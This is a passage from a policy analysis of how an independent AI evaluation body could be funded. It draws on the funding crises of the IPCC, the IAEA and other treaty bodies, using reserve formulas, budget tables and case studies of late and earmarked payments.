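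A payer can also renew the funding but keep the amount the same each year, a policy called zero nominal growth. Inflation then reduces what the budget buys, and the payer never has to announce or explain a cut. At 3 percent inflation, a budget of $100 million would buy after ten years only what $74 million buys today.

Late payment can do similar damage more quickly. Suppose a government owes $22 million of the body's $100 million annual budget in January but pays in October. The year's accounts will balance, but by the end of September the body will have needed about $16.5 million from elsewhere. Without a reserve, it might have to freeze hiring or postpone testing a model until after its release. The government can blame its own budget process, and outsiders will struggle to show otherwise.

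Earmarking lets a funder choose what the body tests. A government could pay generously for tests of foreign models and give nothing for tests of domestic ones. Every report might be accurate, but readers who saw only failures by foreign companies would get a false picture.

Governments and companies can also influence the body through seconded staff, whom they lend to it and usually continue to pay. These staff may have skills that a public body can't afford, but they also have careers to return to. In *Siloes of influence*, Reinsberg and Heinzel treat both staff and money as resources that states use to control international organisations. In a small testing team, losing a specialist may do more harm than losing the money for their salary. The body could reduce the risk by paying seconded staff itself and keeping them away from tests of models from their home country or employer.

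Influence is hardest to detect when managers anticipate what a funder wants. The best evidence of this comes from *Pool or Duel?*, which uses interviews and statistical analysis to study when international organisations share money and information. Staff often had great freedom to choose their partners, but they still designed arrangements that suited their major stakeholders, whether or not governments directly oversaw the negotiations.

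That study concerns cooperation between organisations, not the softening of scientific findings. But a similar habit in an evaluation body might lead a manager to add an extra review for one country's models or replace "dangerous" with "concerning", and an investigator would find no written threat behind the change. Publishing the test plan and release date in advance would help, because outsiders could see when they were changed.

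Stable funding alone would not make an evaluation body independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that researchers who probe AI models may also lose access or face legal threats. Even a body with ample reserves might hesitate to offend a company whose next model it wants to test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the law should insulate public evaluators from the organisations they evaluate. That protection would have to cover access as well as funding.

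### What studies of earmarked money found

There is little evidence on different ways of paying AI auditors, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges. Evidence from development agencies can partly fill this gap, because they receive both core funding, which they can spend as they see fit, and earmarked funding. Earmarked funding grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of their resources in 2020.

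Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, compared 7,571 projects at five international development organisations. The World Bank's own evaluators rated its work on earmarked projects only 0.06 points lower than its work on comparable projects with core funding, on a scale from 1 to 6. But the earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise.

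The results held up when the researchers accounted for the possibility that donors had earmarked money for harder projects. They compared projects within the same countries, sectors and years, and allowed for their size and whether they were pilots. They also used differences between types of loan to predict which projects would receive earmarked money, which partly separates the effect of earmarking from donors' choice of projects.

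The loss of performance, however, was statistically significant at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At the World Bank, the loss was in how well the bank did its job, and the researchers found no similar effect on the projects' outcomes.

In *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) found much the same pattern across whole organisations. They used 64 assessments of 32 organisations by a network of donor countries, and looked separately at results and at internal processes, such as planning and financial control. When the earmarked share of funding was one standard deviation higher, process scores were more than a third of a standard deviation lower, but there was no clear effect on results. The International Organization for Migration, which relied heavily on earmarked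 money, had some of the worst scores for processes and some of the best for results.

Earmarking seems to damage an organization's processes. A donor could fairly conclude that this does little harm to the results that matter, but it is a bigger problem for an evaluation body. People can see whether an aid agency has built a school, even if its paperwork is a mess. They can't see whether a tester missed a dangerous ability, so they have to judge the tester partly by its processes.

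Reporting to donors probably explains part of the damage. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite a count showing that the WHO prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors in 2016, or about eight a day. They also cite a review that linked heavy earmarking at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, to short staff contracts and warned of gaps in continuity and a risk of burnout. A testing team with the same problems would have less time for tests and fewer people who remembered the last model.

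These studies support the claim that conditions on money can weaken competence. They provide less support for the claim about independence, because they measured performance rather than credibility with hostile readers. There is also a practical reason to accept some earmarked money, since Heinzel and colleagues find that it has mainly added to core funding instead of replacing it, so a body that refused it might be smaller. A sensible compromise would be to pay for the main tests with unrestricted money and accept earmarked money only for extra ones.

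### Stable, sufficient and independent funding

Funding is stable if the body knows how much money it will receive, and when, over several years. It is sufficient if it covers the work the body has promised to do. It is independent if no single funder can use it to change a finding or punish the body for one. Funding often has some of these properties but not others.

The UN's radiation committee has stable funding, but Velasco and colleagues note that this funding limits its scale. The committee's lasting authority is good evidence that a body can be credible without being rich. A small budget may even help, since nobody is likely to suspect the experts of doing the job for the money. But the committee only reviews evidence. An AI panel that did the same could win trust on a small budget, whereas a Testing laboratory with little money would soon have too little to report.

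Several UN agencies have large budgets, but donors decide what much of the money is for. The World Food Programme and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, receive about as much earmarked money as the World Bank but far less core funding, according to Reinsberg and Siauwijaya.

Funding can also be independent without being stable. A body might have fifty donors that each give 2 percent of the budget and decide every year whether to continue. No donor could do much harm alone, but a recession could lead twenty of them to leave at once.

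### How long a body could last

Two simple formulas show how much protection a reserve provides. The first gives the runway, which is the time until the reserve falls to its permitted minimum:

T = (R − M) ÷ (S − Y)

T is the runway in years, R is the current reserve, and M is the minimum reserve, which the body might keep to cover staff notice pay if it had to close. S is yearly spending and Y is yearly income. The formula applies only when spending exceeds income, since otherwise the reserve does not shrink.

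The second formula gives the time that a body can survive after one payer leaves:

L = R ÷ (p × S)

L is the survival time in years, and p is the departing payer's share of the budget as a fraction. R and S have the same meanings as before. The formula assumes that the budget was balanced, everyone else keeps paying, and the body neither cuts its spending nor keeps a minimum reserve.

A body that raises and spends $100 million a year, with 22 percent of its income from one government, would lose $22 million a year if that government left. Its income would fall to $78 million, and a $44 million reserve would cover the shortfall for two years if the body could spend all of it. Small changes to these assumptions would greatly change how long the reserve lasts.

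| Situation | Yearly gap | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The government with a 22% share leaves | $22 million | 2 years |
| The same, but the body must keep $11 million | $22 million | 1.5 years |
| An ally with a 15% share leaves too | $37 million | 1.2 years |
| Only the first government leaves, and the body cuts spending by $10 million | $12 million | 3.7 years |
| The departing government's share was 50% | $50 million | 0.9 years |

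Allied governments may resent the same finding and leave together, so it would be safer to treat close allies as one payer when calculating p.

An angry government can also work out how long the body's money will last. If it will run out in five months, a private threat may be enough to sway the body. If it will last two years, the government may have to defend its decision in public throughout that time, perhaps through an election, while the evaluators continue to publish.

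Building up reserves is an expensive way to get that time. The body would need $110 million, more than a full year's spending, to cover five years without the 22 percent payer. If every payer were limited to 10 percent, the existing $44 million would cover the loss of one payer for 4.4 years, though the body would then need at least ten payers. The reserve also has to be cash that the body can spend on anything, because unpaid dues and money earmarked for other purposes would not pay the testers' salaries.

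### Whether secure money makes a body complacent

Preventing funders from punishing a body for honest findings may also leave them unable to penalize bad work. Political scientists have long worried that international agencies with too little supervision will make less effort or pursue their own aims. The radiation committee shows a mild version of this problem. Velasco and colleagues note that it can be slow to evolve or respond to new issues. An AI evaluator with ten years of guaranteed funding might keep running the same tests even if every model had passed them by the second year.

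However, Heinzel and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations that allowed donors more influence scored lower on independent evaluations. This isn't conclusive, since donors may interfere most with organisations that already perform badly, but it is a reason to doubt that tighter control by funders would produce better tests.

The objection is strong against permanent, unconditional funding, but weaker against fixed-term funding with regular quality checks. Outside specialists could repeat a sample of the body's tests and publish any errors they found, and auditors could examine its spending. Member states could review its whole record in the fourth year of a six-year budget, with any change in funding taking effect only after the sixth year.

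Under that arrangement, a government that disliked a finding could still argue for a smaller budget. But it would have to persuade other members and wait at least two years, and by then they could see whether the finding had been right. If most members wanted to punish the body for a correct finding, they could still do so at the end of the funding period, and a larger reserve would only delay the punishment.

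## Voluntary contributions: the climate panel

The IPCC has been drawing on its reserve to fund its work since 2024. Each of its 195 member governments decides whether to contribute and how much. Because the panel publishes detailed accounts, it is a good case for studying what happens to a respected scientific body when voluntary contributions fall short.

### Who pays for the panel's work

The panel keeps its money in a trust fund, which received 3.8 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025. That is very little money for a body whose reports inform climate policy around the world, but the fund doesn't have to pay for the research or the writing. Templeton and Wilkins (2026) note in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the hundreds of scientists who assess the published papers are volunteers. Their universities or research institutes usually keep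 paying their salaries during this work.

Governments pay for some of the other work directly. The panel has three working groups, which cover climate science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Each has a technical support unit, a small office that helps the scientists in charge. An IPCC budget paper (2025) lists 12 governments that support such units, including China, Germany and the United States. Other governments host meetings. The UN's weather and environment agencies, which founded the panel in 1988, provide two senior posts in its secretariat.

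The weather agency used to cover the cost of some administrative services, but from 2026 the trust fund has to pay CHF 300,000 a year for them.

Most of the trust fund's money pays for people from poorer countries to attend meetings. The secretariat budgets CHF 4,000 for each journey and adds 17 percent for meeting costs. It planned 90 journeys for one authors' meeting in 2025, which would therefore have cost the fund about CHF 420,000.

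Some of the money is earmarked. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States gave about CHF 900,000 for a support unit in Malaysia. The secretariat added this sum to the 2025 budget, but it can't be used for travel or translation elsewhere.

The panel's list of payments since 1989 shows how unpredictable gifts can be. The European Union's recorded payments fell from CHF 3.1 million in 2023 to about CHF 40,000 in 2024, although a multi-year grant may explain part of the drop. Japan gave exactly CHF 243,000 every year from 2020 to 2024, but inflation reduced what that sum could buy. China had given about CHF 285,000 in total by mid-2025, less than Germany gave in 2024 alone, and Cambodia's latest gift was CHF 213.

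### How the money fell

In 2024, when Joe Biden was still US president, the panel spent more than it received for the first time. According to the Lowy Institute, the United States gave an average of US$1.7 million a year under Biden and nothing under Donald Trump. In January 2026 the US government gave notice that it was withdrawing from the panel.

A government that stops contributing breaks no rule and owes nothing, so the secretariat can only ask it to reconsider. In July 2025 the secretariat wrote to member countries to ask for more money, and it left a junior post vacant to reduce spending. The panel still spent CHF 6.9 million that year and received only CHF 3.8 million, and its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million.

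The loss of American money, US$1.7 million or roughly CHF 1.4 million at 2025 exchange rates, explains less than half of the CHF 3.1 million shortfall. The drop in the European Union's payments the year before was about twice as large as the American loss. If the United States had kept paying, the reserve would still have shrunk, but more slowly.

Other countries could easily have filled the American gap. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has studied the panel for years, estimates in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that five or six countries could do it by giving less than half a million dollars each. At the panel's session in Bangkok in March 2026, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden promised an increase of 150 percent. But South Korea had given only CHF 87,100 in the first half of 2025, and doubling that would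 cover less than 2 percent of the deficit the secretariat expected for 2026.

Ermira Fida of the panel's secretariat told delegates that the panel had received only 19 percent of its approved 2026 budget by the June climate talks in Bonn, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The UN climate convention, a separate body whose core budget relies on assessed contributions, had received 67 percent of that budget for 2026 by 30 June (UNFCCC, 2026).

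The panel's income may have risen slightly, even though it was only 19 percent of the approved budget. The secretariat expected to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026 after its usual savings, so 19 percent of the budget must have been at least CHF 1.7 million, compared with the CHF 1.2 million received in the first half of 2025. The panel's members had approved a budget far larger than its income, but approving a budget does not commit any of them to pay for it.

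### When the cash would run out

In March 2026 the secretariat projected how long the money would last if income stayed at its 2025 level and the panel went ahead with its planned work. The yearly figures from the IPCC (2026) are as follows, in millions of Swiss francs.

| Year | Cash at the start | Income | Spending | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
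| 2028 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |

The panel would run out of cash by the end of 2028, before completing its current set of reports. In the second half of 2027, its cash would fall below the CHF 5 million that the secretariat wants to keep to pay for an orderly closure. The runway formula gives a slightly later date if it uses only the 2026 figures, because they leave out the rise in spending in 2027 as work on the reports increases.

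The panel would need CHF 5.8 million a year, 52 percent more than it received in 2025, to finish the reports and have CHF 5 million left at the end of 2029. It would still start the next round of reports with almost no reserve. To stop drawing on its reserve, it would have to more than double its income.

In the spring, Jim Skea, the panel's chair, told Inside Climate News that there should be enough money to complete the planned reports and that the situation caused no "existential angst". The secretariat's paper shows that this confidence was reasonable only if governments gave more or the panel spent less.

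### What the cuts would remove

The secretariat also worked out two levels of cuts. In the last row of the table, income is assumed to stay at CHF 3.8 million a year.

| | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings from 2027 | Online, except full panel sessions, one leadership meeting a year and some of the later authors' meetings | All online |
| Translation of new reports | Only summaries and glossaries, in five languages | None |
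| Outreach | 50 to 70 percent less travel, half the media training | No travel or media training |
| Software and data for counting national emissions | Half the 2026 funding | No money from the trust fund |
| Spending in 2027 | CHF 7.1 million | CHF 3.1 million |
| Cash at the end of 2029 | CHF 3.7 million | CHF 12.5 million |

The severe cuts would solve the financial problem, since the panel could keep publishing for years on its 2025 income. The scientific text might be nearly as good, because unpaid authors would still write it. But an official in Senegal or Bolivia who reads French or Spanish but not English would have to wait for someone else to translate even the summary.

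Scientists and officials from poorer countries would lose the most. The Lowy Institute article points out that Australia, Japan and the United States can produce their own climate assessments, while smaller and poorer countries often rely on the panel for information and for a chance to help produce it. Kenya's delegates argued in Bangkok that broad participation by developing countries is essential to the legitimacy of the panel's work. France suggested exploring virtual meetings to save money.

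The panel tried an online meeting in December 2026. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. A negotiator from Chad, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, said fewer than ten of them managed to take part. The agenda that week included the panel's budget. As a result, many of the countries that depend most on the trust fund were absent when others decided how to use it.

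### A budget that members could block

Governments had to meet in December because they had failed to agree on a budget in October. By then the budget dispute had become linked to a dispute over when the three main reports should appear. In 2028 governments will hold a "global stocktake" of their progress under the Paris climate agreement. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in time for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want a slower schedule, according to Basu (2026), *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

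The two sides were arguing over a difference of less than a year in the schedule. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four options that delegates discussed in Addis Ababa. One would finish the last report in September 2028, and the slowest in July 2029. India argued that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists from developing countries. Saudi Arabia complained of a plan driven by the political priorities of a few.

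A budget pays for particular meetings in particular years, so some governments saw a vote for a budget as a vote for a timetable. Skea suspended the October session without agreement on either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session calls the result a "serious funding crisis". In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

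The immediate danger was that the panel would be unable to spend its money. On the March projection, it would still have had about CHF 9.7 million at the end of 2026. But Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend the money it has, even on its everyday work or on meetings of authors. A reserve protects an organisation if a donor leaves, but it doesn't help if the members can block spending.

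The panel works by consensus, so governments that pay very little have as much power to deadlock it as the largest donors. India does not appear in the panel's list of cash contributors since 1989, and Kenya last paid in 2015. Giving these governments less say would be unfair, since the panel exists partly to give poorer countries a voice. But if an evaluation body were protected only from its biggest funders, other members could still deadlock it. A simple safeguard would be a rule that last year's budget continues automatically until members agree on a new one.

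Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, less than four weeks before the money would have been frozen. Skea called it a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice". Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the announcement optimistic and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He accepted that the work could go on, but only "under very difficult conditions".

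### Whether trust fell with the money

So far the crisis has done more obvious harm to the panel's schedule and attendance than to belief in its findings. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner told Inside Climate News that most of the world still relies on the panel's assessments to ground public debate in evidence, but he is a lead author of one of the coming reports and so not neutral. The governments' behaviour is better evidence. They have spent nearly three years fighting over whether the reports appear before the stocktake, and they would have little reason to do so if they expected everyone there to ignore them.

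It is also too early to tell whether lower income has hurt the panel's credibility. The panel completed its last full assessment in 2023, before its income fell, and the first report of the new round, on cities, is not due until March 2027. Critics will have a stronger case that the process was unfair if that report has fewer contributors from Africa, and that the results came too late to be useful if the main reports miss the stocktake.

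The panel had plenty of cash when the Trump administration stopped paying, so a lack of money can't have caused the American withdrawal. Political hostility came before the financial damage, and a better-funded panel would probably have faced it too. The withdrawal therefore does not show that losing money makes people stop believing a scientific body. About 50 Americans were still working as authors and reviewers in the spring of 2026, so the government's departure had not ended the country's scientific involvement.

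The panel's experience therefore only partly supports the claim that a body without stable funding can't stay credible for long. A strong reputation, built over more than three decades, can apparently survive at least two years of poor funding. A new AI evaluator would lack that reputation and might have to publish its first controversial result in a year when its donors paid late.

### Line-by-line approval

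Governments can also put pressure on the panel without touching its budget. Each main report goes through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and finally by governments alone. The member governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers, the short version that most ministers and journalists read, and try to reach consensus on every line. They accept the much longer full report without negotiating it line by line, so readers can compare the two.

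A dispute in Bangkok showed how hard a government may fight over a single topic. The working group on climate science had attached an account of a workshop on tipping points to its progress report. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded that the panel delete the account, arguing that the concept was scientifically flawed and that the panel had never approved the workshop. Saudi Arabia also said that attaching such an account would need line-by-line approval.

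Xiaoye Zhang, a co-chair of the working group, replied that the workshop had followed the rules and that the group had included the account for transparency. The panel's legal officer confirmed that a progress report is not an official IPCC product. When Saudi Arabia refused even to "take note" of the report, Skea moved on, and the account stayed in. Templeton and Wilkins record that Belgium and France objected to deleting the account, although France said it did not favour what the account contained.

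Skea could do this only because nobody had to approve a progress report. If the same passage had been in a summary for policymakers, the scientists would have needed wording that Saudi Arabia and India could accept, or they might have had to drop it. Neither country had to threaten to withhold money to have that influence. Fully funding the panel would not change the approval rule, though a better budget could pay for longer negotiations. Each day of a panel session costs CHF 70,000, so a government that drags out the approval of a summary also uses up money.

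Templeton, a political scientist who leads the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporting on the panel, defends government vetting. She told Inside Climate News that the reports' credibility is very helpful to policymakers because every member country has vetted them. A minister who rejects a finding has to explain why their own government agreed to it. This advantage is hard to get any other way, but vetting may also make the text more cautious than the scientists would have chosen, and people who read only the summary can't easily tell where.

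The bargain would be much worse for an AI evaluator. Climate delegates can negotiate how to describe thousands of already published studies. A test of an unreleased model may be the only evidence, so a government that softened the wording could hide the result completely. The company that built the model might also be based in that government's country. Governments could still approve a yearly review of published research on AI risks, where the climate panel's method fits better.

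### Why testers could not work unpaid

The panel's small budget does not include the large amount of labour donated to it. If 500 scientists each gave 300 hours to a round of reports, their time would be worth CHF 12 million at CHF 80 an hour, more than three times what the trust fund received in 2025. No government can end these donations by leaving the panel, because thousands of separate employers and individuals decide whether to make them. That may be the main reason the scientific work has continued through the crisis.

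Scientists have good reasons to volunteer for the climate panel. The work is close to their own research, they can do much of it from their offices, and their names appear on a report that colleagues will cite. An AI tester would have fewer of these rewards, because the most important results might be secret and the work might have to be done in a secure room. A professor with lectures to give also could not make time whenever a company offered a new model at short notice.

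Relying on volunteers could also create conflicts of interest, because their employers would be paying them. A climate scientist's employer is usually a university with no stake in the findings. But many of the people best able to test advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so an evaluator that relied on unpaid experts might end up borrowing its staff from the firms it was testing. It could recruit academics to design tests and check the methods, but it would still need its own staff to run the tests. It would also need money for computing power, which most volunteers could not donate in large amounts.

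This difference would matter most in a crisis. The climate panel's severe cuts would reduce its planned 2027 spending by 68 percent, from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million, but no authors would be dismissed. A hypothetical testing body might spend $70 million a year on staff, $20 million on computing and $10 million on travel, offices and everything else. To make the same percentage cut, it would have to dismiss more than half of its staff even if it eliminated all its other spending.

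## Contributions fixed by treaty: the nuclear agency and CERN

An organization with permanent staff needs a dependable income. A treaty seems a good way to provide one, because it legally obliges members to contribute. The IAEA and CERN both get most of their money this way, with very different results. In June 2026 the IAEA had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, while CERN was planning a particle collider that would cost about CHF 15 billion.

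### How the nuclear agency divides its bill

The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states owe about €439 million of this as assessed contributions. Inspections and other verification work cost €171.4 million. The rest goes to nuclear safety, nuclear power, uses of radiation in medicine and farming, and administration. Staff pay and benefits take up 74 percent of the operating budget.

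To work out each member's share, the agency starts from the scale that the UN uses for its own regular budget, which depends mainly on national income. The United States pays 22 percent at the UN but 25 percent at the IAEA. The 21 members with the lowest UN rate pay 0.001 percent at both. As the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains, the agency then multiplies everyone else's UN rate by a single number so that the total comes to exactly 100 percent:

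(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 ≈ 0.962

The first bracket is the percentage of the IAEA's bill that the remaining members must cover, and the second is the sum of their UN rates. China's UN rate is about 20 percent, so its IAEA rate is about 19.2 percent.

The agency separately calculates the cost of safeguards, its checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Mayhew and Kirsten, in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, trace this separate calculation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The cost rose sharply, and many of the states newly subject to inspection were poor. In 1971 the members gave these countries a safeguards discount, known as shielding, and richer members made up the difference. The discount has been shrinking since 2006. Only the least developed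 countries still get one, and in 2026 they pay 88 percent of their normal share.

A member with a base rate of 1 percent therefore owes about €2.7 million towards the €266.6 million for general work and about €1.7 million towards the €172.4 million for safeguards. If it is one of the 32 members that cover the remaining discounts, it owes slightly more.

An AI evaluation body might need a similar split. A country with no large AI company could reasonably ask why it should pay to inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek. The body could charge all its members for reviews of the evidence, and charge the states where the big developers are based a larger share of the cost of testing. That would be fairer, but it would also make the body depend even more on the United States and China.

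### What the regular budget leaves out

The IAEA's 2026 plans include another €159.4 million of operating work and €28.2 million of investment that the budget labels "unfunded". The agency intends to do this work if governments or other donors give it the money. The total, €187.6 million, is more than double the 2018 figure of about €88 million.

Nuclear security, which includes keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, relies more on donations than most of the agency's work does. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs €43 million more from donors. The agency set up its Nuclear Security Fund in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its members considered making contributions mandatory but decided on voluntary ones. Mayhew and Kirsten record that some people expected mandatory contributions to follow eventually, but the members never agreed on them. European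 Union governments were still complaining in their *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that this work relied too much on voluntary money.

John Carlson and John Tilemann argue in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that such gifts can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities and make its work less neutral. Tilemann was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, so he may favour the agency, but he has also seen the problem first-hand. The security budget supports their point about priorities. If donors give everything the agency hopes for, the security programme will be about seven times as large as the one the members collectively agreed to fund.

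Donors also have a reasonable case for giving voluntarily. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, budget talks usually stall over the balance between promoting nuclear technology, which many developing countries want, and preventing its misuse. A government that wants more spending on security may have to accept more spending on everything else. In the extreme case, where every programme had to grow at the same rate, adding €1 million to the security budget would add about €60 million to the regular budget. A donor can give €1 million for security without funding those other increases, and can stop giving if the agency wastes the money.

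But some donors created the shortage themselves. Carlson and Tilemann point out that certain governments insisted on small regular budgets whatever the real costs, then gave voluntary money to the programmes they considered vital. This gave them more say over the work than paying the same money as dues would have.

The agency does protect its inspections from this kind of influence, because it has to pay for them from the regular budget. Governments may give money for related work such as research and training, and 23 states had programmes for this in 2023. A donor can pay to develop a better radiation detector but can't sponsor an inspection of a rival's reactor. An AI evaluator would find this rule harder to apply, because much of the judgement in an AI evaluation goes into writing the test. A government that paid only for "research" on new tests could still affect which dangers the evaluators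 were able to find.

A drawback of the rule is that the IAEA can't ask a friendly donor to pay for the inspections when dues are late.

### What a frozen budget buys

The agency's managers proposed raising the budget by 3.8 percent a year in 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices. Member states chose zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at its 2025 level. The decision cost the agency €51 million over the two years, about a third of it in the first year and the rest in the second, after two years of price rises. Managers found €4.4 million in savings over the same period, less than a tenth of the loss.

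After n years, a frozen budget B has a real value of B ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ, where i is the yearly inflation rate. For the IAEA's €442.1 million, the results in 2026 prices are as follows.

| Years without an increase | Inflation of 3% | Inflation of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €417 million | €410 million |
| 5 | €381 million | €367 million |
| 10 | €329 million | €304 million |

At 3 percent inflation, the ten-year loss of €113 million, or about 26 percent, would equal about two-thirds of what the agency now spends on verification. The IAEA spends €324.1 million a year on pay and benefits. If these rose by 3 percent a year, the same staff would cost €435.6 million after ten years, nearly all of the current operating budget of €436.1 million. That would leave almost nothing for travel, equipment or laboratories, so the agency would have to dismiss people long before then.

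The IAEA has not yet had a decade like this. Its regular budget rose from €341.7 million in 2014 to €415.9 million in 2023, mostly through adjustments for inflation. The adjustments did not always keep up with rising prices. For 2023 the agency needed an 11.6 percent increase to keep its purchasing power, but members approved 6.6 percent.

Large payers have pressed for limits since at least the 1960s, when the main Western contributors began to coordinate in what became known as the Geneva Group. They understandably worry that, without some limit, a majority could vote for programmes that a few countries would have to fund. A member at the lowest rate owes the IAEA roughly €4,000 a year and has the same vote in its General Conference as the United States, which owes about €110 million. Carlson and Tilemann mainly object to the use of the same limit for every agency. A translation office might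 be able to do the same work with fewer people, but an inspectorate has little control over its workload, and the amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards is at a record level.

European Union governments said in May 2026 that repeated zero-growth budgets were real cuts and would not be sustainable. They then agreed to support another for 2027 in what they called a spirit of consensus.

### When members pay late

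The IAEA's members must pay within 30 days of receiving the bill or by 1 January of the year it covers, whichever is later. The only penalty is that a member more than two years in arrears can lose its vote. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent long defaults, but a government can pay every bill eleven months late without penalty. The United States and China together account for about 45 percent of the budget, so if each fell almost two years behind, the agency would be missing about 90 percent of a year's income and both could still vote.

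The threat of losing its vote does not always make a member pay, even after a long default. The United States stopped paying dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after it admitted Palestine as a member in 2011. The United States lost its vote in 2013 and did not start paying again for another decade.

In November 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a serious shortage of cash because of late payments. The European Union said in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) that all its member states had paid in full. By May 2026, IAEA members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions, equal to 28 percent of the 2025 bill. The EU called the increase unprecedented in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). At the end of 2021, members had owed €81.2 million.

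Grossi told the board in June 2026 that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). An auditor had recently approved the agency's accounts without reservations, so bad bookkeeping was not the cause.

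A country that owes money under a treaty must still provide it through its national budget. The US Congress later cancelled $201.8 million of the money it had provided for dues to international organisations in 2025. The Trump administration withheld another $521 million while it asked Congress to cancel that as well. Even in ordinary years, the United States has usually paid its dues late in the calendar year because its financial year starts in October.

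The IAEA depends heavily on its two largest payers, the United States and China. If it spends its budget evenly, it needs about €37 million a month. If those two paid nothing and every other member paid in full on 1 January, the agency would run out of money in the second half of July. Its managers have proposed a larger reserve, equal to one month's budget. The EU supports the idea, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027. That reserve would keep the agency going until the second half of August. To reach the end of the year, it would need about €200 million, more than five times the proposed reserve.

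The agency survived August, but the crisis was still going on when its members met in Vienna in September. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reports that the US government was limiting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies. The State Department had itself said their work directly served American national security.

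In November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of banned weapons, had a similar crisis. It was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution for 2026, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that it would pause operations in December to take stock. It might also have to suspend its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

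### Whether the shortage changed any findings

There is no good evidence that the shortage of money changed what the IAEA's inspectors reported. The worst gap in their work in 2026 was in Iran, and full funding would not have prevented it. The agency stopped all its field work there in February because of the war. Grossi told the board in June that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). They had just resumed work at one site, the Bushehr power plant. In November Iran said that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

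Grossi also said in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable, and that the agency had no double standards. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier and was one of the governments whose money the IAEA urgently needed. His statement is weak evidence that the agency was still willing to offend a large contributor, because it was about a drone strike on a power plant in the United Arab Emirates and did not mention the United States.

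A funding shortage could also weaken inspections without making any report inaccurate. The agency's inspectors, who number about 800, carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year. If it cancelled a tenth of these checks, it would have about 300 fewer chances to catch a violation. Few outsiders would notice unless the agency published both its planned and completed checks.

Carlson and Tilemann say the late payments amount to bullying and risk influencing the agency's programmes. That may describe the effect of the late payments better than the motive for them. The United States has also fallen behind on its payments to the UN and the chemical weapons organisation, and it no longer contributes to the IPCC's trust fund. These institutions do such different work that an objection to one inspector's finding is unlikely to explain all the missing money. A general dislike of international organisations,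 or a wish to make them reform, would explain it better.

Still, governments sometimes withhold dues as punishment. In 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor. The United States stopped taking part in the agency and withheld its contribution. It returned the following year after getting assurances that Israel could participate fully. The dispute was over a political vote, and no inspector had to change a report, but the agency's members learned that such a vote could lead a government to withhold its dues.

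### The same problem at the United Nations

At the start of the summer, the UN expected to run out of cash at about the same time as the IAEA. A senior official warned that the UN's regular budget had enough money to cover its legal obligations only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. Members owed more than $6.5 billion across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two international courts.

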